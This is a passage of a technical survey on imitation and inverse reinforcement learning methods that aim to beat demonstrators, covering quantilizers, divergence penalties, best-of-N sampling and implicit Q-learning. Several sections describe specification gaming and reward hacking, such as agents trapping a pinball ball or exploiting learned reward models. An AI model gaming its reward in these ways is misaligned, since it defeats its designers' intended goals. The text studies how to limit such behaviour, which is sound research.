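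max(0, α × (policy's cost − demonstrator's cost) + β),

where β is the margin by which the policy should win and α sets how much a shortfall on this cost counts. The total is either the sum over all the costs or the largest single value.

Suppose α and β are both 1, and the policy has a time cost of 4 and a jerkiness cost of 6. Compared with a demonstration with costs of 7 and 5, the policy's time cost is lower by more than the margin, which contributes 0, but its jerkiness cost is higher by 1, which contributes 2. Compared with a sloppy demonstration with costs of 20 and 15, both contributions are 0, so that demonstration has no influence on training, whereas it would worsen the policy learned by a method that imitates the average.

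Training starts with guessed weights and finds the behaviour with the lowest weighted cost. It then raises the weights of the costs on which this behaviour does not beat the demonstrations by the margin, adjusts the α values and repeats.

Ziebart and colleagues call behaviour γ-superhuman if it is at least as good as a fraction γ of human demonstrations on every listed cost. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor.) They prove a bound on γ for people whose demonstrations were not in the training data. Suppose that s of the N training demonstrations are close enough to the policy's performance, or far enough ahead of it, to influence training. Then, on average over possible training sets,

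γ ≥ 1 − s/N.

With 200 demonstrations, 30 of them influential, the policy should match or beat at least 85% of new ones. If one demonstration is left out and the policy is retrained, a demonstration that had no influence leaves the policy unchanged, and the policy still beats it. Only the influential demonstrations can therefore count as failures. The bound assumes that new demonstrations come from the same population as the old ones. It covers all the costs jointly only when the total subdominance is the largest single value. When the total is the sum, the bound applies to each cost separately.

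The experiment used the sum. It is the only one in this section that trained on demonstrations by people, twenty of whom each moved a computer cursor to 300 circular targets. The six costs were the squared position, velocity and acceleration of the cursor, both along the line to the target and across it, each added up over the whole movement. After training on 200 of the tasks, the policy was tested on the other 100, where it matched or beat 78% of the human movements on all six costs. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that fits the average demonstration, matched or beat 50%. Removing the slowest movements from its training data raised this to 72% at best.

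In the remaining 22% of cases, the person was better on at least one cost. Also, if the designers leave out a cost, such as strain on the user's wrist, a policy can be 100% superhuman by this definition and still do worse than everybody on that cost. Ziebart's team also assumed that the learner knows or can simulate how its actions change the situation, which is easy for moving a cursor and much harder for driving.

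### Double exploration and the value of novelty

More recent work has beaten the expert by rewarding the policy for leaving the demonstrations behind. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine three rewards:

- The imitation reward is higher when a second network has trouble telling the policy's behaviour from the expert's.
- The curiosity reward comes from a model that has learned from the demonstrations to predict what happens next. The policy earns more where the model predicts badly, which tends to be in situations unlike the demonstrated ones.
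- The exploration bonus pays for reaching situations that differ from the rest of the policy's own recent play.

The method, called imitation learning with double exploration, needs very few demonstrations. In each of six Atari games, the learner received only the first tenth of an expert's play up to its first lost life. The expert was again a reinforcement learning agent, this time after 10 million steps of training on the true score. Zhao's team also tested the rewards in different combinations and divided each average score by the expert's:

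| Rewards used | Score relative to the expert, averaged over six games |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.37 |
| Imitation and exploration bonus | 0.64 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 |
| Curiosity | 4.87 |
| Curiosity and exploration bonus | 4.71 |
| All three | 5.33 |

The full method beat the expert in all six games, but its results varied widely between training runs. In Q\*bert, it averaged 70,566 points with a standard deviation of 75,310.

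Every combination that included curiosity beat the expert on average, and the two without it did not. Dropping the imitation reward from the full method reduced the average only from 5.33 to 4.71. The demonstrations still mattered in that test because the curiosity model had learned from them, but mainly as a record of what was already familiar. The policy was rewarded for its distance from the expert rather than penalized for it.

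This works in Atari because a player who keeps reaching new screens is usually making progress. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes seeking novelty also earns the true reward. On simulated robots, where that connection is weaker, the full method beat curiosity alone by much less. In Walker2d, the full method scored 998 and curiosity alone scored 997. The researchers concede that their method may be extrapolating something besides the expert's intention.

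They also prove that a theoretical version of the algorithm approaches the best possible trade-off between imitating the expert and seeking novelty. The proof does not cover the version they ran, and it does not establish whether that trade-off suits the task. If a car learned from careful drivers, skids and collisions would be among the least familiar situations, so the curiosity reward would encourage the car to reach them.

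## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of demonstrations

Unlike D-REX and the novelty-seeking methods, a quantilizer limits how far a policy can move from its demonstrations, because it copies only the fraction q of the demonstrator's behaviour that earns the highest proxy reward. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth, which caps its density ratio relative to the demonstrator at 10.

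Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market. If the reward counts only profit, a policy that maximises it will cause a market crash whenever doing so is profitable. A policy that samples from the most profitable tenth of human trading would cause a crash at most ten times as often as human traders do. The same limit applies to indirect ways of getting a high reward. A system that only has to do well enough might build a second system that maximises the reward without limit, but a quantilizer will rarely do this if people hardly ever do.

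### The cap on every action

Let D(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy reward and, starting from the best, gives each one the probability D(a)/q until the total reaches 1. The last action in this process gets only what remains, and every action below it gets nothing. With q = 0.1 and four possible actions, the result might look like this:

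| Action | Proxy reward | Demonstrator's probability | Quantilizer's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 4% | 40% | 10 |
| Second | 8 | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Third | 5 | 36% | 0% | 0 |
| Worst | 4 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

Every action above the last one to receive any probability has a density ratio of exactly 1/q, so only that last action needs a proof. Let p be the demonstrator's total probability for the actions above it. The last action then gets 1 − p/q. The process ends there because p + D(last) is at least q, and dividing by q gives

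D(last)/q ≥ 1 − p/q.

The last action's probability is therefore at most D(last)/q, and no action exceeds the cap.

At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the demonstrator exactly. As q approaches 0, it always takes the highest-reward action that the demonstrator ever takes, which is equivalent to maximising reward under a support limit.

### Hidden losses and a guaranteed minimum

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out how much a quantilizer can lose when its reward is incomplete. The intended reward U\* has two parts:

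U\*(a) = U(a) + I(a).

The explicit reward U is the proxy that the system receives. The implicit reward I is everything else the designers care about. The system does not receive it because nobody has written it down.

No policy could guarantee a good result if I, the part of the objective that the reward leaves out, could take any value. Carey therefore assumes that the demonstrators do reasonably well on I. Demonstrations are k-adequate if the average of I under the demonstrator's behaviour is at least −k.

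In the stock market example, let U be the profit per trade and I the uncounted damage to other people, both in thousands of dollars. If k is 0.1, human traders do at most $100 of this damage per trade on average. They might do $100 of damage every time, or $100 million once in a million trades.

Suppose first that I is never positive, so that whatever the designers left out can only make an action worse. Since no density ratio exceeds 1/q, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's, or k/q. This gives the guarantee

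expected U\* ≥ expected U − k/q.

Suppose k is 0.1, the demonstrators' mean explicit reward is 5, and the mean is 9 for their best 10% of actions and 10 for their best 1%.

| Policy | Mean explicit reward | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Top 10% (q = 0.1) | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Top 1% (q = 0.01) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Sampling from the top 1% of actions instead of the top 10% raises explicit reward by 1 but raises the worst-case hidden loss by 9. The guarantee of 0 for the top 1% assumes this worst case, in which all the hidden loss comes from those actions. If every action had the same hidden loss of 0.1, the top 1% would have a net reward of 9.9.

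### Why no other policy guarantees more

Taylor proved that this guarantee is the best possible when I is never positive. Any other policy has some largest density ratio r, and the designers can't rule out that the demonstrators' entire hidden loss comes from the action with that ratio. If it does, the policy loses rk, because it takes that action r times as often as the demonstrators do.

Any policy with a largest ratio of r therefore has the same worst-case loss as the quantilizer with q = 1/r. The policy cannot have a higher mean explicit reward, because the quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows. So for every policy there is a quantilizer whose guarantee is at least as good. A policy that takes an action the demonstrator never takes has no guarantee, since k-adequacy does not limit the harm that action might do.

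Carey uses this result to criticise the usual way of combining reward and imitation, which is a weighted sum of the two. If the system always picks the action with the highest sum, its density ratio can be enormous. With k = 0.1, always taking an action that the demonstrator takes one time in a thousand risks a hidden loss of 100. For continuous actions, such as joint forces, the demonstrator's probability of any exact value is zero, so the hidden loss at the chosen force could be arbitrarily large without changing the demonstrator's average. To Carey's knowledge, every published algorithm that mixed the two objectives was a variation on the weighted sum.

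This worst-case argument requires a hidden loss concentrated at exactly the chosen force. In most physical tasks, though, slightly different forces have similar effects, and if the demonstrators often used a harmful range of forces, the harm would show up in their average. A weighted sum can work well in practice, as it has in driving.

### When the hidden part can be good

The guarantee weakens if I can be positive, because a demonstrator's good deeds may then conceal harm. Suppose that I is never higher than c. Compared with that maximum, the demonstrators lose at most k + c on average, and a quantilizer loses at most (k + c)/q. Carey's more general guarantee follows:

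expected U\* ≥ expected U − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

In the example above, a c of 0.1 lowers the guarantee for the top 10% from 8 to 7.1. A c of 0.5 lowers it to 3.5, which is worse than the 4.9 for imitation.

With no upper or lower limit on I, the quantilizer has no guarantee. Suppose the best tenth of actions each have a hidden reward of −1,000 and the others have +111. The demonstrators' average is

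0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 111 = −0.1,

so the demonstrations are still 0.1-adequate. The quantilizer keeps all of the harm and none of the benefit, and it loses 1,000. The same construction works with a million in place of a thousand, and against every policy that differs from the demonstrator at all. Only exact imitation still guarantees 4.9.

Carey also considers hidden rewards that can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −b. The optimiser, which always takes the action with the highest explicit reward, then guarantees that reward minus b. If the best action scores 10 and b is 3, the optimiser guarantees 7, the top 10% only 6 and imitation 4.9. If b is 6, the figures are 4, 3 and 4.9. One of the two extremes always offers the best guarantee, because all the hidden benefits may lie in the actions that a quantilizer drops. (The theorem in Carey's paper goes further, and puts every policy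 at or below both of the extremes' guarantees. Its proof supports only the larger of the two as a limit.)

A lower limit on hidden losses does not hurt the quantilizer if I is also never positive, and the top 10% still guarantees at least 8. The harm depends on whether the low-scoring demonstrations contain something valuable that the reward does not measure, such as drivers who finish late because they stopped to let people cross. MIRI reports a related weakness from Taylor's paper, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If people's everyday choices often have large unforeseen effects, the good and bad effects may cancel out on average across all the demonstrations but not across a selected tenth of them.

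### A family of penalties between imitation and maximisation

KL divergence and the quantilizer's cap belong to one family of measures, the Rényi divergences. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, proposes using the family to choose a point between imitation and maximisation. For a new policy P and a demonstrator D, the divergence of order α is

ln( E[(P(a)/D(a))^(α − 1)] ) / (α − 1),

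where the average E is over the actions that P takes. At α = 1 the formula divides by zero, but as α approaches 1 it approaches KL divergence. As α grows, the largest ratios dominate the average, and in the limit the divergence is just the logarithm of the largest one.

Suppose the demonstrator takes some action 1% of the time, the new policy takes it 20% of the time, and the probabilities of the other actions shrink in proportion. The largest ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the demonstrator's is then 20.

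| Order α | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 (KL divergence) | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 2.82 |
| Infinite | 3.00, which is ln 20 |

The chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues use against reward hacking corresponds to α = 2.

The designer looks for the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the divergence. At infinite α, the best policy is a quantilizer whose q depends on β. At α = 0, the divergence depends only on which actions the policy ever takes, so a policy can act almost as a pure maximiser without any penalty, by choosing the highest-scoring action 99.9% of the time and imitating the demonstrator the rest of the time.

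At α = 1, the best policy multiplies each D(a) by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The objective is also a weighted sum of reward and imitation, but it scores the whole distribution instead of a single action, so the policy does not collapse onto one choice. The policy's density ratios can still be large. If β = 1, nearly all the demonstrator's actions score 0, and one action that the demonstrator takes once in 100,000 times scores 10, the policy takes that action about 18% of the time, a ratio of roughly 18,000. With k = 0.1, the worst-case hidden loss is about 1,800.

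The post also describes a task in which the quantilizer's cap keeps the success rate low. A person and an AI system can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but they use different methods, and the system cannot reproduce the person's. Its imitation therefore usually fills in the grid wrongly. If the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds once in 100. A lower α would let the system solve nearly every puzzle, but without any guarantee that it solves them as a person would.

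### Carey's three experiments

Carey replaced the reward in three existing simulated tasks and tested quantilizers on the modified versions, whose names include "RR" for "robust reward".

| Task | Human trajectories | Proxy reward | Intended reward | What the optimiser learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | The car's position to the right, at every step | Reaching the finish line in few steps | To stay on the right-hand hill without finishing |
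| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | The robot's average forward lean at the ankle | Time before falling plus distance covered | To lean forward and fall over |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | The score in the game | The score minus a penalty for keeping the ball trapped between two bumpers | To trap the ball, which then bounces indefinitely |

The experimenter recorded the Mountain Car trajectories by playing the game. Carey and a student volunteer controlled the hopping robot with six keys for about four hours in total. The paper lists 1,462 of the robot trajectories as Carey's and 2,273 as the student's, together 100 fewer than the stated total. The pinball games came from the Atari Grand Challenge, a collection of games played by people.

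For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded trajectories by proxy reward and trained a clone on the top fraction, q. The two baselines were a clone trained on all the trajectories and the optimiser, a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. The paper is inconsistent about the values of q. The methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results graph shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the discussion of the results also mentions 0.01.

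In all three tasks, the optimiser got a high proxy reward but a low intended reward, and the quantilizers got a higher intended reward. A quantilizer clearly beat the plain clone only in Hopper, and only at q = 0.01. Larger fractions gave no substantial improvement there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the clone. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is true of the optimisers but not of imitation.

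These results are nearly the opposite of what the theory suggests. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applies only to Pinball, because the implicit reward there is a penalty and can never be positive. The quantilizer did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee because the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit.

The most likely explanation for the Hopper result is that people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so choosing the trajectories with the most lean gave the quantilizer better hopping to copy. The relationship stopped holding only when the optimiser pushed the lean far beyond what people had done.

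In pinball, the proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell. Cloning higher-scoring games did not produce a higher-scoring policy, so the experiment hardly tested the trade-off between reward and hidden loss. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% contains about 38 trajectories in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in pinball. Carey points out that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas the networks in these experiments learned approximations from a sample of the demonstrator's behaviour.

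Hopper's policies departed from the definition in another way. At each moment, a person could push each of three joints forwards, backwards or not at all, recorded as 1, −1 or 0. The clone predicted a probability for each option but then applied the average. If it gave 50% to 1, 30% to 0 and 20% to −1, it pushed with a force of 0.3. No demonstrator could have done that, so the policy was outside their support and no cap on the density ratio applied. It was the most successful of the quantilizers, even though it was one of those that followed the theory least closely.

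### Whole episodes and single steps

In tasks with many steps, a quantilizer can select whole episodes or select at every step. Carey treats an episode as one action, so the cap of 1/q applies to the whole episode. If the quantilizer selects at every step, the ratios multiply. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

A game with two turns shows the difference between selecting whole episodes and selecting single actions. In each turn the player names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the demonstrator names numbers at random. The best eighth of all pairs add up to at least 1.5. A policy that samples from these pairs earns 1.67 on average and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely as the demonstrator does. Sampling instead from the best eighth of numbers in each turn earns 1.88 on average but makes some pairs 64 times as likely. To bring that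 ratio down to 8, the policy would have to sample from the best 35% of numbers in each turn, which earns 1.65 on average, slightly less than selecting whole episodes with the same limit.

If each choice does its own separate harm, selecting at every step is much safer than the multiplied ratio suggests, because expected harm rises by at most a factor of 1/q at each step and therefore in total. The multiplied ratio matters when harm depends on a combination of choices. For example, a system might buy or sell one share every minute, where human traders do each half the time. The system can choose freely without exceeding a ratio of 2 in any minute, so if each trade does a separate, fixed amount of harm, the total at most doubles. But if another computer recorded every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, then ran the record as a program, the system could write any program, including a harmful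 one.

When choices affect later situations, designers can compromise by limiting the share of time the policy spends in each situation to 1/q times the demonstrator's share. The k/q guarantee still holds if the hidden loss depends only on which situations the policy is in. For a task with a finite number of situations and known rules, linear programming can find the policy with the best guarantee in a reasonable time.

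Selecting recorded episodes by their reward can favor luck. Suppose half the demonstrators always earn 5, and the other half gamble, with a 10% chance of earning 20 and a 90% chance of earning nothing. The top 5% of episodes all belong to gamblers who won. A policy cloned from these episodes will gamble every time and earn 2 on average, less than the steady demonstrators. Taylor's definition avoids this because it ranks actions by their expected reward, whereas Carey's experiments ranked trajectories by the reward they actually received.

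### Choosing q without knowing k

The best q depends on k, which the designers cannot calculate because it measures what they failed to write down, but they can find out how much the choice of q depends on it. In the earlier example, where the mean explicit rewards were 5, 9 and 10, the top 10% has the best guarantee for any k between about 0.011 and 0.44. The top 1% is best below that range, and imitation is best above it. Halving q adds k/q to the possible loss, so it improves the guarantee only if the mean explicit reward rises by more than k/q.

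Inspecting the demonstrations can reveal common harms, but rare ones are easy to miss. An accident that does 10,000 units of harm and happens once in 100,000 demonstrations is enough to make k equal 0.1. A random sample of 1,000 demonstrations would contain no such accident 99% of the time. Designers who then concluded that k was close to zero might choose the top 1%, with its guarantee of 0. For harms they know how to measure, designers can instead use data to set the limit on the density ratio, as Prinster and colleagues do.

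In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) derive a rule for an agent that uses observed rewards instead of demonstrations. The agent visits every state in its environment, observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each, picks a random state from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. Some states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward can be wrong. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have an observed reward of δ or more.

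The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ), so the expected true reward is at least

δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

This is highest when δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold should be 0.9, and the agent can count on a reward of 0.81. If 0.1% are corrupt, the threshold should be about 0.97, and the reward is about 0.94. Under the same conditions, an agent that goes to the state with the highest observed reward can end up with almost nothing, because that state may be corrupt.

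Random choice helps because corrupt states are often the ones that look best. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would bring no advantage if the environment had placed the corrupt states at random. They also show that it matters whether the agent samples states or actions. In their example, one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With many actions, a policy that randomizes its choice of action reaches the corrupt state nearly every time, while an agent that samples between the two states reaches each half the time.

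A smaller q also requires more computation, because a system has to draw about 1/q samples from its model of the demonstrator to find an action in the top fraction q. A simple approximation is best-of-N, which draws N samples and takes the one with the highest proxy reward. The chance that an action appears among N samples is at most N times its probability in a single draw, so best-of-N has a ratio cap of N. For the same cap, a true quantilizer selects actions with slightly higher proxy reward on average. The best of 10 samples is on average at about the 91st percentile, while a random action from the top 10% is on average at the 95th.

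Even with the cap, best-of-N can choose the samples that the reward overrates most. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-N is open to reward hacking in language models when the learned reward is accurate only for typical responses. Without changing N, it subtracts a penalty from each response's predicted reward that is larger for more unusual responses. This lowers the scores of responses whose high rewards are most likely to be mistakes. If the penalty works as intended, it makes a larger N less risky, but the ratio cap is still N regardless of which score is used to rank the responses.

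Another forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that quantilizing is worthwhile. A language model trained on human text could supply the base distribution, but selecting the best of 1,000 responses takes 1,000 times the computation and provides only about 10 bits of selection (2^10 = 1,024). Developers might gain more by using that computation for a larger model. The post also argues that every increase in capability loosens the safety guarantee by the same amount, because an outstanding plan and a disastrous one may be equally rare in the base distribution. A reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from imitation, and need not be safer than the imitation itself. The reader thought the worst danger was that the demonstrations themselves might be unsafe. A LessWrong reference entry, *Quantilization*, calls the quantilizer more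 of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

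## Implicit Q-learning: expectile regression on recorded actions

Cloning the best recorded episodes cannot combine the good start of one episode with the good ending of another. Suppose a robot in a maze once walked from A to B and then got lost, and another time wandered into B by accident and walked straight to the exit. Neither episode is worth copying whole, but together they contain a complete route. Q-values can join the two halves, because the second episode raises the value of being at B, and therefore the value of walking there from A. Researchers call this stitching. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which stitches episodes together without estimating the value of any action missing from the records.

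### Why Q-learning overrates untried actions

For each recorded step from a situation s to a situation s′, ordinary Q-learning trains a network to predict

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and the maximum covers every action a′ that the system could take in s′. Because the maximum includes actions that nobody took, it tends to pick out the overrated ones.

If ten untried actions are all worth 5 and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate averages about 8.1, which is 3.1 too high. With a hundred untried actions, it averages about 10. The excess also spreads to earlier steps, because the target for each step includes the estimate for the next one. If every later situation added another 3.1 and γ were 0.99, the total excess would be about 300.

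Some earlier methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Others, such as Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), lower the value estimates for unfamiliar actions. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that both kinds have to balance improving the policy against the risk of relying on bad estimates.

A simpler remedy is to replace the maximum with the action the demonstrator took next. The calculation then uses no untried actions, and Q becomes the value of taking an action and afterwards behaving like the demonstrator. One-step methods learn these values and train a policy to choose the actions with the highest values. But the values are misleading when the demonstrator usually acts badly from a good position. Kostrikov and colleagues show this in a small U-shaped maze, with data from one optimal route and 99 episodes of random moves. Whatever move the agent chose, it landed in a random place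 a quarter of the time. The one-step values fell to almost zero a short way from the goal, because random moves seldom reach it, and the resulting policy was poor. IQL's values were close to optimal.

### Expectiles and quantiles

IQL replaces the maximum over all actions with an upper expectile over the recorded ones. The expectile of a set of values at level τ is the number m that minimises the average of

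- τ(x − m)² for values x above m, and
- (1 − τ)(x − m)² for values x below it.

This τ is unrelated to the sampling temperature of the chess models. At τ = 0.5, values above and below m have equal weight, and m is the mean. As τ rises above 0.5, the loss gives more weight to values above m than to those below it, so m moves towards the largest value.

In this example, four equally frequent actions have Q-values of 0, 2, 4 and 10. The table also gives the quantile, which is the value that a fraction τ of the actions do not exceed.

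| τ | Expectile | Quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | anywhere from 2 to 4 |
| 0.7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 10 |

At τ = 0.9, the best action's value is 2 above the expectile of 8 and contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The other three values are 8, 6 and 4 below it and together contribute 0.1 × (8 + 6 + 4) = 1.8, so the two sides balance.

A quantile depends only on the order of the values. If the best action were worth 100 instead of 10, the 0.7 quantile would still be 4, but the 0.7 expectile would rise from 5.5 to 44.9. Quantiles can also miss rare good actions. If 5% of the recorded actions are worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the 0.9 quantile is 0 and the 0.9 expectile is 3.2. However, because expectiles are sensitive to the size of the values, one badly overrated action can pull the estimate up.

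IQL would also work with quantiles, but Kostrikov and colleagues chose expectiles because the method needs only a single estimate per situation, and an expectile requires just a small change to the squared error that reinforcement learning already uses. Expectile regression also worked somewhat better than quantile regression in their tests.

### The three losses

IQL trains a network V for the value of a situation, a network Q for the value of an action in a situation, and a policy π. Each has its own loss, averaged over the recorded steps:

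- V(s) minimises the expectile loss on Q(s, a) − V(s), so it becomes the upper expectile of the recorded actions' Q-values.
- Q(s, a) minimises the ordinary squared error (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))².
- The policy maximises exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) × ln π(a|s).

Training alternates between the value function V and the action-value function Q, and the policy does not influence either. IQL trains two copies of Q and uses the lower estimate to offset some of the remaining overestimation.

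Kostrikov's team could have used a single value network by applying the expectile loss directly to r + γQ(s′, a′), but they explain that this would overvalue lucky outcomes. The target varies both because the demonstrator chose different actions and because the same action led to different outcomes. An upper expectile doesn't separate the two, so it favors high targets even when they come from chance outcomes that a policy can't control.

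The earlier gamble has a 10% chance of earning 20 and earns 2 on average. The 0.9 expectile of its outcomes is 10, so (ignoring the discount) the single network would assign it a value of 10, twice that of a safe action that always earns 5. With separate networks, the squared error first averages the gamble's outcomes to 2. If demonstrators choose the two actions equally often, V is then the 0.9 expectile of 2 and 5, which is 4.7.

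The Q network needs several outcomes of the same choice to average out luck. In tasks with continuous movements, nearly every combination of situation and action occurs only once, so the network has to average over similar combinations instead. If it memorises individual outcomes, lucky ones will still produce high Q-values.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates, V rises with τ and approaches the best value that any policy can achieve using only actions the demonstrator sometimes takes. IQL therefore ranges from evaluating the demonstrator at τ = 0.5 to maximising reward within those actions as τ approaches 1. In practice, training becomes harder as τ gets closer to 1, so designers have to compromise on its value.

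### The policy implied by an expectile

Every expectile is also the ordinary average value of some policy. Let D(a) be the demonstrator's probability of action a, and let w(a) be τ if Q(a) is at least V and 1 − τ if it is lower. The expectile loss is at its minimum where its derivative is zero:

Σ D(a) w(a) (Q(a) − V) = 0.

Solving for V gives

V = Σ D(a) w(a) Q(a) / Σ D(a) w(a).

V is the average Q-value under a policy that multiplies each of the demonstrator's probabilities by w(a) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define this policy in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* and prove that its Q-values are exactly those of an idealised version of IQL. The optimism in V therefore comes from assuming that a somewhat better version of the demonstrator will act from now on.

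For the four actions above, the implied policy at τ = 0.9 is as follows.

| Q-value | Demonstrator | Implied policy | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 75% | 3 |
| 4 | 25% | 8.3% | 1/3 |
| 2 | 25% | 8.3% | 1/3 |
| 0 | 25% | 8.3% | 1/3 |

The average Q-value of this policy is 0.75 × 10 + 0.083 × (4 + 2 + 0) = 8, the same as the expectile.

When τ is at least 0.5, no weight is smaller than 1 − τ, so neither is the average weight Σ D(a) w(a). The density ratio of any action is its weight divided by this average, and the largest weight is τ. The ratio therefore cannot exceed

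τ/(1 − τ).

The limit is 2.3 at τ = 0.7, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. It works like the 1/q cap of a quantilizer, except that the implied policy never drops a recorded action completely. At τ = 0.9, every action keeps at least a ninth of its original probability.

An action reaches the upper limit only if actions above the expectile are very rare. If the demonstrator takes them with total probability p, their ratio is τ/(pτ + (1 − p)(1 − τ)), which is 3 in the example because p is 25%. But per-step ratios multiply, so a sequence of seven actions, each with a ratio of 9, could become more than four million times as likely.

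### What τ controls and what the temperature controls

Nobody deploys the implied policy. The policy that IQL deploys comes from the third loss, advantage-weighted cloning. It is behavioural cloning in which each recorded action counts more the further its Q-value is above V, a difference called the advantage. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the result is proportional to

D(a) exp(β(Q(a) − V)).

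V is the same for every action in a given situation, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Once the Q-values are fixed, the ideal policy's choice among actions therefore depends on β, not τ. The table shows this policy for the same four actions.

| β | Probability of the best action | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain cloning) | 25% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 42% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 3.7 |
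| 1 | 99.7% | 4.0 |

The figures are the same whether V is 4 (τ = 0.5) or 8 (τ = 0.9). A higher τ still affects the policy indirectly, because it makes the value estimates more optimistic about the future. This raises V in later situations and changes which earlier actions look worthwhile. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strongly the policy favours actions with high estimates.

Advantage-weighted cloning amounts to maximising the Q-value with a KL penalty that weakens as β rises, so it shares the weakness of other KL limits. Suppose demonstrators take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, and its Q-value is wrongly estimated at 10 while every other action has a Q-value of 0. At β = 3, the policy that exactly maximises this objective would choose the disastrous action nearly every time. Kostrikov's team clip all the weights at 100, which reduces the rate to about one decision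 in 10,000. The policy implied by expectile regression at τ = 0.9 would choose it in at most nine decisions in a million.

The network's generalisation can move the policy even further from the demonstrators. The policy in these experiments is a Gaussian, which has a single peak, so like the averaging clone it can steer straight at an obstacle that the demonstrators passed on the left or the right. Limits on weights or density ratios do not apply to such an action.

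Neither τ nor β limits harm that the reward omits. If the quickest way to open a door damages its hinges and the reward counts only speed, the damage does not appear in Q, V or the weights. A higher τ raises the estimated value of situations that lead to the quick method, and a higher β makes the policy use that method more often.

### Results on benchmarks and human demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues tested IQL on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. Scores are normalised so that 100 is roughly expert level. The locomotion tasks involve three simulated robots that run or hop. In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot must find its way to a goal. The table gives averages over the data sets in each group.

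| Method | Locomotion, nine data sets | Ant mazes, six data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning all the data | 51.9 | 16.7 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 74.0 | 22.4 |
| One-step method | 76.1 | 20.9 |
| CQL | 77.6 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 76.9 | 63.0 |

Cloning the best tenth of episodes is essentially how Carey built quantilizers. IQL was only slightly better than this on the locomotion data, which contain many near-optimal episodes. The larger mazes have few such episodes or none, so stitching matters much more. In the two data sets from the largest maze, cloning the best tenth scored 0 and 6.0, while IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5.

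IQL used τ = 0.9 and β = 10 for the mazes, and τ = 0.7 and β = 3 for locomotion. Kostrikov's team varied τ in the mazes and found that larger values were crucial for a good score. With a low τ, each position's value is based on what an average demonstrator would do next, and the average demonstrator achieves little in the mazes because the data is full of aimless episodes.

Those data came from artificial agents. D4RL also has human demonstrations of four tasks with a simulated robotic hand. For these, IQL used τ = 0.7 and a much lower β of 0.5.

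| Task | Cloning | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 63.9 | 37.5 | 71.5 |
| Hammering a nail | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Opening a door | 2.0 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| Moving a ball | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

IQL clearly beat the clone only on the pen task, and all three methods did badly on the other tasks. On another pen data set, which mixes human demonstrations with runs by a clone, IQL scored 37.3 and plain cloning 37.0, while a one-step method scored 60.0. Kostrikov and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning methods perform about as well as imitation on the hand tasks. These results also compare IQL with clones of the demonstrators, so they do not show whether it did better than the people themselves. Later experiments on physical robots address that question more directly.

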